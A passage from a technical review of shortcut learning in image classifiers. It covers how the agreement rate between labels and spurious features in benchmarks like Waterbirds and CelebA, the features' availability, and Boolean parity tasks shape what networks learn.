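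Retraining only the last layer worked much better on pretrained networks and bird photographs with two spurious features, a background and a watermark. It brought worst-group accuracy to 95.7 percent, compared with 98.2 percent for retraining the whole network. Last-layer retraining on Waterbirds therefore shows what a pretrained network learns when the background is the only spurious feature, and other datasets with p = 95 percent can give a different result.

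### How strong the association is in other benchmarks

Most benchmark designers chose the agreement rate themselves. UrbanCars, from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022), pairs a car's body type with two spurious features at once, the background and a second object. Its training set has 4,000 images in each class.

BFFHQ is a biased set of real face photographs, with age as the label and gender as the spurious feature. *BiaSwap* (2021) describes selecting the 19,200 training images from a collection of 70,000 so that age and gender would be strongly associated, which left mostly young women and old men. *Learning Decomposable and Debiased Representations via Attribute-Centric Information Bottlenecks* (2024) gives the share of images that conflict with this association as 0.5 percent.

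The researchers did not set the associations in two of the table's datasets, Follicles and the version of CelebA with hair colour as the label. The Follicles dataset contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, which Delzer and Bender used unaltered. The task is to classify each follicle as primordial or growing by its layers of cells, but growing follicles also tend to be larger.

| Benchmark | Label | Spurious feature | Agreement rate p | Set or found | Exceptions |
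|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Kind of bird | Background | 95% in both classes | Set | 240 of 4,795 images |
| UrbanCars | Body type of car | Background and a second object | 95% for each | Set | 5% for each feature |
| Spawrious, one background per breed | Dog breed | Background | 97% and 87% in two training sets | Set | 3% and 13%, all on a shared neutral background |
| Spawrious, groups of breeds and backgrounds | Dog breed | Background | 100% | Set | None |
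| BFFHQ | Age | Gender | 99.5% | Set by selecting photographs | About 96 of 19,200 images |
| CelebA hair colour | Blond or not | Gender | 55% overall, 94% among blond people | Found | 1,387 blond men among 24,267 blond people |
| Follicles | Stage of growth | Size | 82% | Found | 272 of 1,507 images |

The rates that researchers chose run from 87 to 100 percent, and the two found in real data are 55 and 82 percent overall. Those two datasets show that associations well below 95 percent can matter, though they are too few to show what is typical of real data. The network that Delzer and Bender trained on Follicles correctly classified 84.5 percent of all test images but only 48.1 percent of those in its worst group. The 48.1 percent figure is rough because the test set had only about 150 images.

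The ranking of these datasets by agreement rate does not match their difficulty. Alavi trained a ResNet-50 from pretrained weights on several of them, using the same optimiser. Worst-group accuracy was 74.1 percent on Waterbirds and 20.0 percent on UrbanCars, although the agreement rate is 95 percent for every spurious feature in both. UrbanCars is harder partly because its worst group can have two misleading features at once.

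On CelebA, where the overall rate is only 55 percent, worst-group accuracy was 44.8 percent. Only 2 percent of the men in the training set are blond, compared with 24 percent of the women. Being male is therefore strong evidence against blond hair, while being female is much weaker evidence about hair colour. CelebA also has about 25 times as many blond men as Waterbirds has waterbirds on land, so having more exceptions does not guarantee better accuracy on them. Some of the errors may instead come from CelebA's labels, which Delzer and Bender note are inconsistent and sometimes wrong.

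### Why 95 percent is convenient

Sagawa and colleagues did not justify their choice of 95 percent, but it is useful for studying shortcuts and testing corrections, partly because the failure is large while average accuracy still looks good. In their main experiment, the network scored 97.3 percent on average and 60.0 percent in its worst group. At p = 50 percent, Kirichenko and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 91.9 percent, which leaves little to correct.

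The other advantage is that 5 percent of the images contradict the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues used them in group DRO, a training method that gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. With a similar search for good settings, worst-group accuracy was 63.7 percent with standard training and 91.4 percent with group DRO. Kumar instead sampled all four groups equally often during training, which raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3 to 85.8 percent.

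Delzer and Bender point out that group DRO and last-layer retraining both need examples from every group, so neither works at p = 100 percent, where the minority groups are empty. Even at 98 percent, with a small dataset, they had only two validation images in each minority group and could not reliably choose settings for the corrections.

An agreement rate of 95 percent also suits methods that have to find the minority images without group labels. Many of them train a first network and treat its errors as likely exceptions. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculated how well this should work. Suppose the first network follows the spurious feature in all but a share ε of images, whichever group they belong to. It then misclassifies a share ε of the majority images and 1 − ε of the minority images, so the minority share of its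 errors is

(1 − ε)(1 − p) / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)].

Garg and colleagues set ε to 2 percent and p to 95 percent for Waterbirds, which gives 72 percent. Keeping ε at 2 percent and changing p gives:

| Agreement rate p | Minority share of all images | Minority share of the first network's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 84% |
| 95% | 5% | 72% |
| 99% | 1% | 33% |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 20% |

At 99 percent agreement and above, most of the errors would be ordinary mistakes on majority images. The formula assumes that the network follows the spurious feature in 98 percent of images, which is less realistic at lower agreement rates because the feature is weaker, even though those rates seem better in this table. At 95 percent, the first network still relies on the shortcut, and there are enough exceptions to make up most of its errors.

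Convention probably also matters, because once a dataset is widely used, new results are easiest to compare with old ones at the same setting. Kirichenko and colleagues called their 95 percent version "Original", and Alavi used 95 percent again for the backgrounds in a new set of bird pictures.

### What a single setting hides

A result at 95 percent does not show how reliance changes with the strength of the correlation. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy was 18 points lower at 95 percent than at 50 percent, and another 35 points lower at 100 percent. They did not test between 50 and 95 percent, so the loss at 70 percent could be anywhere from negligible to nearly the full 18 points. A later section describes an experiment on these birds that varies the background correlation in smaller steps.

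Results at 95 percent may not carry over to 100 percent either, because the last few exceptions can change what the network learns. In the experiment with a digit above a car or truck, a new last layer could recover the vehicle at 99 percent but not at 100. A correction that looks reliable on Waterbirds, even one that needs no group labels, might therefore fail when the training data contain no exceptions.

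A single dataset also fixes both the share of exceptions and their number. In Waterbirds, the exceptions make up 5 percent of the data, or 240 images, and only 56 of these show waterbirds on land. A dataset 100 times larger would have 5,600 waterbirds on land at the same agreement rate, and learning a general rule from them might be easier for a network than memorising each one. An experiment at one size and one rate can't show whether the share or the number matters more.

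Results from a symmetric dataset such as Waterbirds may also not carry over to a one-sided dataset, where the spurious feature is uninformative within one class. Delzer and Bender made four datasets, including the squares described earlier, in a symmetric version with 98 percent overall agreement and a one-sided version with 74 percent. They trained one ResNet-18 on each version without pretraining, then retrained its last layer on eight images from each group.

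| Dataset and spurious feature | Symmetric: worst group before and after | One-sided: worst group before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 1.8% → 4.8% | 12.0% → 50.0% |
| CelebA smiling, opacity of a watermark | 7.3% → 34.1% | 1.0% → 1.5% |
| CelebA blond, gender | 38.2% → 35.8% | 40.6% → 41.8% |
| Camelyon17 tissue scans, colour cast of the hospital | 9.2% → 23.0% | 42.1% → 60.5% |

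Before retraining, the average accuracy across the four groups was 3.5 to 20 points higher in the one-sided version of every dataset, as one would expect with only one rare group instead of two. Worst-group accuracy was much higher in the one-sided version for the tissue scans, but lower for the smiling faces, where the network failed on nearly every image in the rare group.

The one-sided association can do this much damage because one value of the spurious feature is still very informative. In these datasets, the value that is rare in one class is 25 times as common in the other. That makes it almost as strong a clue as in the symmetric version, where the ratio is 49 to 1. The other value is only about twice as common in the first class as in the second.

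Last-layer retraining also helped far more in one version than in the other, but this was the one-sided version for the squares and the symmetric version for the smiling faces. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because there was only one network per version and retraining used only eight images per group. Even so, the results give little reason to assume that a correction tested on Waterbirds, where both classes have the same 95 percent split, will work equally well on one-sided data such as CelebA.

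## When an easy feature beats a more reliable one

In *Learning from Failure*, the same 99 percent association between colour and digit harmed networks trained to identify the digit far more than networks trained to identify the colour. Li's two-feature model cannot explain this because it treats both features as equally easy to read. Hermann and colleagues varied ease and reliability separately and found that a network can rely more on an easy feature than on one that predicts the label better.

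### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues call the probability that a feature points to the correct label its predictivity. For a spurious feature this is the agreement rate p, but the term also applies to the core feature, which may be imperfect. Availability covers everything that makes a network use a feature more than its predictivity would justify. Since this definition refers to an effect on the network, nobody can read availability directly off a photograph. The researchers therefore made artificial data in which they could control it:

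1. Each item has a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut.
2. Each number follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +μ in one class and −μ in the other. The sign of the number is the feature's guess at the label.
3. An amplification factor, α, multiplies each number, which then sets how far the input moves along a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. The network receives the sum of the two movements.

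The separation μ determines predictivity. A feature's sign gives the correct label with probability Φ(μ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, so a separation of 0 gives 50 percent, 0.52 gives 70 percent and 1.28 gives 90 percent. Amplification does not affect predictivity, because multiplying a number by a positive factor does not change its sign. Amplifying a feature is comparable to repeating it across more pixels or increasing its contrast.

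In the main experiments, the core feature predicted the label correctly 90 percent of the time and the shortcut between 50 and 90 percent. The shortcut was amplified up to 64 times as much as the core feature, and only the ratio of the two amplification factors matters. Within each class, the values of the two features had a covariance of 0.6, so the features tended to be wrong on the same items.

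### Measuring shortcut bias

To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers. With the network's decision ŷ written as 0 or 1, and z_s and z_c for the shortcut and core numbers, reliance on the shortcut is

(2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z_c)| ),

where n is the number of grid points. A classifier that uses only the shortcut scores 1, one that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0.

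Shortcut bias is the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best statistical classifier, which for these data is a weighted sum of the two feature values. When the shortcut is right 85 percent of the time, its ideal weight is about 0.4 times that of the core feature. Including it at that weight raises accuracy only from 90.0 to 90.7 percent, because the two features share many errors. When the shortcut is right 78 percent of the time, its ideal weight is about zero.

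### Experiments with amplified features

The standard network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It trained for 100 epochs on 3,200 items, half from each class. Each result is an average of ten runs.

When both features were right 90 percent of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. The best classifier would weight the two equally, so any positive bias means the networks relied too much on the amplified feature. With enough amplification, the networks were also biased towards a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature. The pattern was similar when the researchers changed the covariance to 0.4 or 0.8.

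A positive bias does not always mean that the shortcut influences the network more than the core feature does. The paper illustrates one network with a bias of 0.53. On this grid, the best classifier's reliance at p = 85 percent is about −0.67, so a bias of 0.53 there would mean a reliance of −0.14. Such a network would use the two features almost equally, although the best classifier depends mainly on the core feature.

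The researchers then changed the network and kept the data fixed. With an amplification ratio of 64 and p = 85 percent, the bias grew as they added layers. In another comparison, where both features were right 90 percent of the time and the ratio was 32, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than networks with only linear units. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

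Learning speed probably explains part of this. In gradient descent, the update to a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so a network learns to use an amplified feature sooner. Further training can still correct a linear network's early reliance on that feature, because only one linear rule is best for these data. A nonlinear network can fit the same training items in many ways, and the solution it reaches may depend on what it learned first.

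Amplification is only one way to make a feature easier. In another experiment, Hermann and colleagues amplified both features equally but passed the core feature through additional layers of a random nonlinear network before adding it to the input. The networks trained on these inputs relied more on the shortcut. Colour and shape differ in a similar way in the digit experiments.

### Larger objects in images

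Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, showed that a feature's size in an image affects whether a network prefers it. They used ten simple features: four colours, three shapes and three textures. Each class had a pair of features, such as a blue circle and a plus sign, and both appeared in its training images, so a ResNet-18 could learn the class from either one. The test images combined features from different classes, so the network's classification showed which feature it preferred.

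The networks' preference for a feature rose linearly with the number of pixels it covered. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the ranking reversed. They found no consistent preference for colour, shape or texture once they controlled for size. Varying a colour's hue, or making two colours more alike, lowered the networks' preference for those colours.

They also made one feature less predictive by leaving it out of some of its class's training pictures, and preference for it again fell linearly. Those pictures lacked the feature but did not contain a misleading one, so the result is not directly comparable with agreement rates in datasets such as Waterbirds.

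Hermann and colleagues combined size and misleading cues in one experiment. Each picture contained a square, which was the core feature, and a circle, which was the shortcut, at random positions. The colour of each shape encoded one of the two hidden numbers. The circle covered 400 to 2,000 of the picture's 50,176 pixels, or one to five times the square's area.

A ResNet-18 trained from scratch became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew, even though both objects predicted the label correctly 90 percent of the time. With the circle four times as large, the bias remained even when the circle was less predictive than the square, although the circle covered only about 3 percent of the picture. A spurious object can therefore have an advantage while filling little of the image, as long as it is larger than the object that defines the label.

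### Where the balance tips in theory

Hermann and colleagues also used the neural tangent kernel to derive a condition for when a ReLU network favours the shortcut. The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. In a very wide network the kernel hardly changes during training, so the kernel and the data determine what the network learns.

To compare the features, they calculated how the network's predictions would respond to a small rescaling of each one. With one hidden layer of ReLU units, the predictions are more sensitive to the shortcut when

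α_s · μ_s > α_c · μ_c,

where s stands for the shortcut and c for the core feature. In other words, the network favours the feature for which availability times class separation is larger.

For example, suppose the shortcut is right 85 percent of the time and the core feature 90 percent. Their separations are 1.036 and 1.282. If both are equally available, the core feature has the larger product of separation and availability. The shortcut has the larger product once it is more than 1.282 / 1.036, or about 1.24, times as available as the core feature.

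Solving the condition for the agreement rate gives the threshold p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(C) / r), where r is the availability ratio and C is the predictivity of the core feature. The network favours the shortcut when the agreement rate is above this threshold.

| Availability of the shortcut relative to the core feature | Switch point if the core feature is right 90% of the time | Switch point if it is right 99% of the time |
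|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 80% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 88% |
| 4 | 63% | 72% |
| 64 | 51% | 51% |

The first row matches Li's result for equally easy features. In the other rows, a more available shortcut needs a weaker correlation with the label. A shortcut that is right 95 percent of the time, the usual rate, would need to be only about 1.4 times as available as a core feature that is right 99 percent of the time.

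A core feature that is always right has infinite separation, so no finite ratio would overcome it. Li's model predicts the same, but the experiments on cleanly labelled digits contradict that prediction.

### Approximations behind the formula

These switch points indicate the direction of the effect but are not precise predictions. The derivation covers only very wide networks with one hidden layer, and it replaces part of the ReLU kernel with a simpler quadratic function. For two inputs at right angles, the exact function gives 0.32 and the quadratic gives 0.27. For inputs pointing in the same direction, the values are 1 and 1.06.

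A bigger problem is that the derivation assumes almost no variation within each class, while the conversion from separation to predictivity assumes a standard deviation of 1. If all members of a class were nearly identical, both features would almost always be right, so one could not be right 85 percent of the time and the other 90 percent. Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations by fitting the exact ReLU kernel to 50 training samples, and the pattern held, but the standard deviation in that check was only 0.01.

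The formula does not give the size of the preference. The first eight derivatives that measure sensitivity are the same for both features, and a difference appears only in the ninth. For linear networks there is no difference at any order, which agrees with the finding that they are relatively unbiased. But this lack of difference is partly a consequence of the measure, which ignores the overall size of a network's output. In the derivation, rescaling a feature changes only that size when the network is linear.

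The experiments agree with the formula but don't show whether the switch occurs at the ratio it predicts, because they used ratios far above the 1.24 needed at p = 85 percent. The depth experiment used a ratio of 64, and the test with a less predictive circle used 4.

### Varying the background correlation in bird photographs

To test whether networks also overuse easy features in photographs, Hermann and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the label at different rates. The bird matched the label in 99 percent of the training images. Each training set had 1,200 images, so when the background matched the label 95 percent of the time, only about 60 images had a misleading background. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and tested it on 1,000 images in which bird and background agreed and 1,000 in which they conflicted.

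As p rose, accuracy increased sharply on the agreeing pictures and fell sharply on the conflicting ones. The best statistical classifier was much less sensitive to p. One can see why by treating bird and background as two yes-or-no clues with independent errors. At p = 95 percent, the odds are 99 to 1 that the bird is right and 19 to 1 that the background is. When they conflict, the odds still favour the bird by about 5 to 1, and an ideal classifier would follow the bird whenever p is below 99 percent.

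Hermann and colleagues inferred that the background is more available than the bird because its predictivity cannot account for the network's behaviour. However, the ideal classifier is given the bird's type, while the network has to learn to recognise many species from 1,200 pictures. If the network often misidentifies the bird, the core feature is in practice less than 99 percent reliable. Some of the gap between the network and the ideal classifier may therefore come from the small training set, and could narrow with more images or pretraining.

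The researchers found the same pattern in CelebA portraits when the label was "Attractive" and the other feature was "Smiling". As smiling became more predictive of the label in training, accuracy rose on the portraits where the two agreed and fell where they conflicted. This example is less clear-cut than the bird example because people may judge a face to be more attractive when it is smiling, in which case smiling would not be entirely spurious.

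### Making the background harder to use

Hermann and colleagues then tested availability more directly by altering the pictures while keeping agreement rates fixed. They used eight kinds of bird per class, training sets of 800 to 1,200 images, and 400 conflicting test images. They trained at least 500 networks for each kind of alteration.

| Alteration | Range |
|---|---|
| Larger bird, leaving less background | Bird size from 5% to 95% |
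| Parts of the background removed | 1 to 8 of the cells around the bird in a 3 × 3 grid |
| Background colour removed | Colour or greyscale |
| Fine background detail removed | Finest remaining detail from 224 down to 2 cycles per image |
| Uniform random noise added | Amplitude from 0 to 255 |
| Smooth, cloud-like noise added | Several intensities |

All six alterations made the networks rely more on the bird. Enlarging the bird is the hardest to interpret, because it makes the bird easier to see and also shrinks the background. Removing cells or colour from the background leaves the bird unchanged, so those results are better evidence that the background's availability matters. Maps of the image regions that most affected predictions agreed with the accuracy results. They centred on the bird in a network trained with a bird size of 80 percent, and mainly on the background in one trained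 at 40 percent.

Pretraining on ImageNet reduced the effect of the alterations but did not eliminate it. The researchers tested this with a ResNet-50, training only a new last layer so that the network could reweight existing features but not learn new ones.

Noise can have the opposite effect when it covers the whole image. In a two-class version of Colored MNIST, Li and colleagues found that random input noise increased networks' preference for colour over digit shape. This is probably because noise across the whole image obscures shape more than colour, whereas noise restricted to the background obscures only the shortcut. They also found that smaller training batches reduced this preference. The agreement rate at which a network starts to rely on a shortcut may therefore depend on training settings as well as on the images.

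### How correlation affects availability

Hermann and colleagues designed their data, so they could set predictivity and availability independently. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) measured availability in trained networks and found that it rises with the shortcut's correlation with the label.

Their measure also uses the neural tangent kernel. A kernel can be broken down into patterns across the dataset, called eigenfunctions, each with a number called an eigenvalue. In a very wide network trained with squared error, the remaining error on a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue, η is the learning rate and t is training time. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

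To measure a feature's availability, Lim and colleagues list the label that the feature would assign to each of 500 training images and calculate how closely this list aligns with the patterns that have the largest eigenvalues. If g is the list and K is the table of kernel values for every pair of images, the measure is

gᵀKg / (‖g‖² · ‖K‖),

where ‖·‖ denotes overall size. In digit images with a small patch as the shortcut, availability rose as they enlarged the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. This agrees with the earlier findings on object size.

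They also derived why a more common combination of features has more influence on a linear network. Suppose the training images form separate clusters, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, whose average images point in unrelated directions. After training with squared error, the weight on a cluster's direction is

w = πm / (v + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the images, m is the distance of its average from zero and v is the variance within clusters. With two balanced classes, each majority cluster has a share of p/2 and each minority cluster has (1 − p)/2. Setting m to 1 and v to 0.1 gives:

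| Agreement rate p | Weight for a majority cluster | Weight for a minority cluster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 0.83 | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 0.83 | 0.05 | 17 |

The majority weight barely changes above 80 percent, while the minority weight falls towards zero. This resembles the experiments with coloured digits and borders, where much of the loss in accuracy came above 95 percent. The example is simplified. A real cow on sand shares many features with a cow on grass, so the network can transfer what it learns from one to the other.

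If v were zero, every weight in the table would be 1 and the agreement rate would not affect the trained network. Lim and colleagues therefore call the near-zero variance in Hermann and colleagues' derivation "somewhat risky". In Lim and colleagues' tests on four artificial clusters, a small ReLU network's decision boundary shifted towards the larger clusters only when the variance within clusters was substantial.

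In photographs, Lim and colleagues compared the true label with a "shortcut label" that summarised what a network had learned. They gave each combination of true label and spurious feature the class that the network predicted for most test images in that combination. On Waterbirds, the network classified about 53 percent of the waterbirds on land as landbirds and was right about most pictures in each of the other three groups. The shortcut label therefore counted a picture as a waterbird only if it showed a waterbird on a water background. Its availability was about 0.02 higher than the true label's on average over five runs with squared error. A small difference is expected because the two labels agree on 98.7 percent of the training images.

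Availability also depends on what the network has already learned. Lim and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs when 95 percent of the cats had dark fur and 95 percent of the dogs had light fur. In a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the shortcut label, fur color, was more available than the true label for much of training, and the network's predictions followed it. In a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, the true label was more available throughout and the predictions mostly followed it, even though fur color agreed with the true label just as often.

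The availability measure can still fail to identify the feature a network uses. In another test, Lim and colleagues made the birds in Waterbirds 40 percent smaller and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. Its predictions on test images were closer to the background than to the true label, even though the background had lower measured availability. At the start of training, the network classified every image as a landbird, which is correct for more than three quarters of the training images, and this raised the measured availability of the true label. Testing the network on images whose background conflicts with the label would have shown its reliance on the background directly.

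## Boolean features: how a strong correlation slows learning of the core feature

The experiments on availability mostly measured how much a network relies on a feature after training. A strong correlation can also change how long the network takes to learn the core feature. Qiu and colleagues studied this with artificial data in which each input is a row of bits, each +1 or −1. The core and spurious features are both Boolean functions, rules that turn several bits into a single +1 or −1. This let the researchers set the spurious feature's difficulty and its agreement rate separately.

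### Parity and staircase functions

The harder kind of rule they used is parity, which is the product of the bits. It equals +1 when an even number of bits are −1, and −1 when an odd number are. These are four of the eight possible rows of three bits:

| Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Flipping any one bit reverses the parity, so two of the three bits predict it no better than guessing. A network therefore gains no accuracy from finding only some of the right bits, and the time it needs to learn a parity grows exponentially with the number of bits.

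Staircase functions are easier to learn. For three bits x₁, x₂ and x₃, the rule adds x₁, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ and gives +1 if the total is zero or more. In the second row of the table, the three terms are +1, −1 and +1, so the result is +1. The first bit alone gives the right answer 75 percent of the time, and a network can improve on that by learning the other bits one at a time. Training time grows only polynomially with the number of bits. Qiu and colleagues think staircases resemble real images more closely than parities do, because the loss falls in a similar way during training.

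Every input contains some core bits, some spurious bits and some irrelevant ones. The researchers generated each example in three steps:

1. They decided at random whether the two features would agree, with probability p that they would.
2. They drew a row of bits at random from all the rows that fitted this decision.
3. They used the value of the core feature as the label.

The core feature therefore always predicts the label correctly. Raising p makes the two features agree more often, but the core bits on their own remain completely random. In one of the main tasks, the core feature was the parity of ten bits and the spurious feature was the parity of four.

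### Training time and the bend at 80 percent

Qiu and colleagues trained a small network with 100 hidden neurons on a continuous supply of new examples, so it could not memorise them. They counted how many epochs of 10,000 examples the network needed to learn the core feature. They considered the feature learned when the network reached 97.5 percent accuracy on data where the spurious feature is uninformative, which equals 0.95 on their measure of twice the accuracy minus one.

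Training time hardly changed until p reached about 80 percent, then climbed steeply. With parities, learning slowed much further once p passed 90 percent.

Simpler spurious features caused longer delays, as the results on availability would suggest. But a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature still slowed the network considerably. Repeated runs with parities differed widely when the spurious feature was both complex and strongly correlated with the label, so the bend could appear in the wrong place on a curve from a single run. Runs with staircases were much more consistent.

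When training used a fixed dataset instead of an endless supply of examples, slower learning led to lower final accuracy. With 40,000 examples of the parity task, final results were much worse at high agreement rates. With 20,000, many runs ended with the core feature poorly learned, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. A staircase task used 60,000 examples, a ten-bit spurious feature and a 14-bit core feature. Accuracy on balanced data was 88 percent after training at p = 50 percent and 78 percent after training at p = 90 percent.

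### Why the core feature is learned more slowly

A network that has learned only the spurious feature does best on the training data by assigning probability p to the class that the feature indicates. Its output before conversion to a probability is then a score of log(p/(1 − p)) in favour of that class.

With the logistic loss, an example's influence on the next update is proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and p is 95 percent. The network assigns the wrong class a probability of 5 percent on each of the 950 majority examples and 95 percent on each of the 50 minority examples. The total influence is 950 × 0.05 = 47.5 for the majority and 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 for the minority, or 95 altogether. If the spurious feature carried no information, the network would start with a probability of 50 percent for the wrong class on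 every example, and the total would be 500, so the ratio of the two totals is 0.19.

The general formula for this ratio is

4p(1 − p).

Qiu and colleagues proved that the gradient for the core feature shrinks to exactly 4p(1 − p) times its value on a perfectly balanced dataset. This factor equals one minus the square of the correlation coefficient. The majority and minority always have equal total influence at this stage, so their effects on the spurious feature cancel out and only the reduced gradient for the core feature remains.

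| Agreement rate p | Gradient for the core feature, relative to p = 50% | Time for the same progress, relative to p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 25 |

The last column assumes that learning time is inversely proportional to the size of the gradient. When p is close to 100 percent, halving the share of minority examples roughly halves the gradient and doubles the learning time. At p = 100 percent the factor is zero, which fits the coloured-border experiment, where a network trained without exceptions scored at chance once the borders were removed.

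This calculation applies only when the network has fully learned the spurious feature and has not begun to learn the core feature. The slowdown is milder later in training. Qiu and colleagues give a formula for a network that has some confidence in the core feature, and as that confidence grows, the factor approaches the square root of 4p(1 − p). At p = 95 percent, the factor rises from 0.19 toward 0.44, and at 99 percent from 0.04 toward 0.20.

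The calculation also assumes that the network learns the spurious feature first. This described the parity tasks well, where the network went through a stage of following the spurious feature completely. With staircases, there was no such stage because the network learned the simpler parts of both features at the same time. This is also a problem for correction methods that treat a first network's errors as likely minority examples. On the harder staircase task, the examples these methods flagged never matched the true minority well. The number of examples in both sets, divided by the number in at least one, stayed below 0.5 throughout training.

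### Is there a real threshold at 80 percent?

The factor 4p(1 − p) changes smoothly through 80 percent. Its reciprocal, the relative training time, rises by 0.6 between 50 and 80 percent and by more than 20 between 80 and 99 percent. With linear axes, this curve looks flat and then steep, so some of the observed bend may come from the choice of scale.

Qiu and colleagues suggest two further reasons for a sudden rise, both as hypotheses. One is that the two features compete from the first step of training. The gradient for the spurious feature grows with its correlation, so it exceeds the gradient for the core feature only above some agreement rate. For parities, their formulas make it possible to calculate this rate. The gradient on the spurious bits is proportional to 2p − 1 and falls quickly as the number of bits rises. For a core parity of ten bits in an input of 21 bits, the two gradients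 are equal at the following rates:

| Bits in the spurious parity | Agreement rate at which the gradients are equal |
|---|---|
| 4 | 52% |
| 6 | 62% |
| 8 | 82% |

These rates are only a guide because the formulas apply to a particular choice of starting weights. They still suggest that initial competition cannot explain a bend at 80 percent when the spurious parity has only four bits, because the spurious feature would already have the larger gradient at agreement rates just above 50 percent. Initial competition is a more plausible explanation when the two features are almost equally hard. If this explanation is correct, the bend should move to a lower agreement rate as the spurious feature gets simpler.

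The other reason is that gradient descent undoes what it has learned more slowly when p is high. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier result for a linear model with two features, in which the weight on the spurious feature takes exponentially long to return to zero. This could add to the delay, but it does not by itself single out 80 percent either.

### Separate neurons for the two features

With unlimited data, the network eventually learned the core feature at p = 90 percent. One group of neurons in the hidden layer developed large weights on the spurious bits early in training and kept them. The neurons that later learned the core bits had not responded to the spurious feature at the start. Qiu and colleagues saw the same division in a four-layer network. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that neurons which have learned the spurious feature receive no gradient towards the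 core feature late in training. A very small network might therefore have too few neurons left to learn the core feature at all.

Neurons are harder to assign to features in networks trained on photographs. The researchers retrained the last layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one, and each time counted the neurons with large weights.

| Dataset | Neurons used for the core feature | Neurons used for the spurious feature | Used for both |
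|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 |
| Handwritten digit joined to a photograph of a car or truck | 86 | 81 | 5 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 |

Removing the shared neurons made little difference in the first two datasets. On Waterbirds, accuracy from the remaining neurons fell from about 92 to 89 percent for predicting the bird and stayed at about 91 percent for predicting the background. The neuron counts depend on the cut-off for a large weight, and the researchers used a different cut-off for the digit images than for the other two datasets.

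When p was high, the network retained the spurious feature after learning the core one. Late in training, the researchers could still recover the spurious feature from the hidden neurons by training a new last layer, even when they had penalised large weights. When p was about 60 percent, the spurious feature faded over time.

The loss function explains why training does so little to make the network forget the spurious feature. It is the loss from Li's two-feature model without the penalty on large weights. Let k again be the weight on the core feature and s the weight on the spurious one. When k is zero, the best value of s is log(p/(1 − p)), or 2.9 at p = 95 percent. As k grows, the best value of s falls, but only towards half of that, or 1.5. The spurious feature remains useful because it increases confidence in the correct answer on majority examples, which make up most of the data.

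The last layer keeps this weight on the shortcut, so retraining that layer can help a great deal. In the parity task, retraining on balanced data reduced the average last-layer weight on the spurious neurons from 0.97 to 0.01, while the core neurons kept an average weight of 0.57.

### A proof for very rare exceptions

Qiu and colleagues analysed separate moments of training and had to assume what the network had learned by each one. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024) proved that a network's early outputs separate examples that have a spurious feature from those that don't, but their proof relies on an approximation that makes the network nearly linear. LaBonte and Muthukumar followed an ordinary two-layer network from its random starting weights to the end of training.

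In their task, the input has d bits. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. This is two-bit parity with the sign reversed. The third bit is the spurious feature and agrees with the label at rate p. The other bits are random. The network trains on new examples at every step, as in the main experiments by Qiu and colleagues.

Margalit Glasgow had already proved how much training such a network needs to learn XOR when no spurious feature is present. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the same number of steps is not enough when minority examples are extremely rare. By then, accuracy approaches 100 percent on majority examples and zero on minority examples as d grows. Training proceeds in two main stages:

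- **Growth of the shortcut.** The weights on the spurious bit and on the XOR feature both grow exponentially, but the spurious weight has a large head start. A single bit has a direct correlation with the label, while each of the two XOR bits has none by itself. The network soon predicts the label almost entirely from the spurious bit.
- **Suppression of XOR.** The network becomes confident on majority examples, so they have less and less influence on the weights. There are too few minority examples to make up for this, and the growth of the XOR weights shrinks exponentially as confidence rises.

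In the second stage, each update to the spurious weight is roughly proportional to p minus the network's confidence in the spurious bit. The weight stops growing when confidence reaches p, which is where Qiu and colleagues began their calculation. When minority examples are rare enough, confidence does not reach p within the theorem's number of steps, so the spurious weight grows throughout them.

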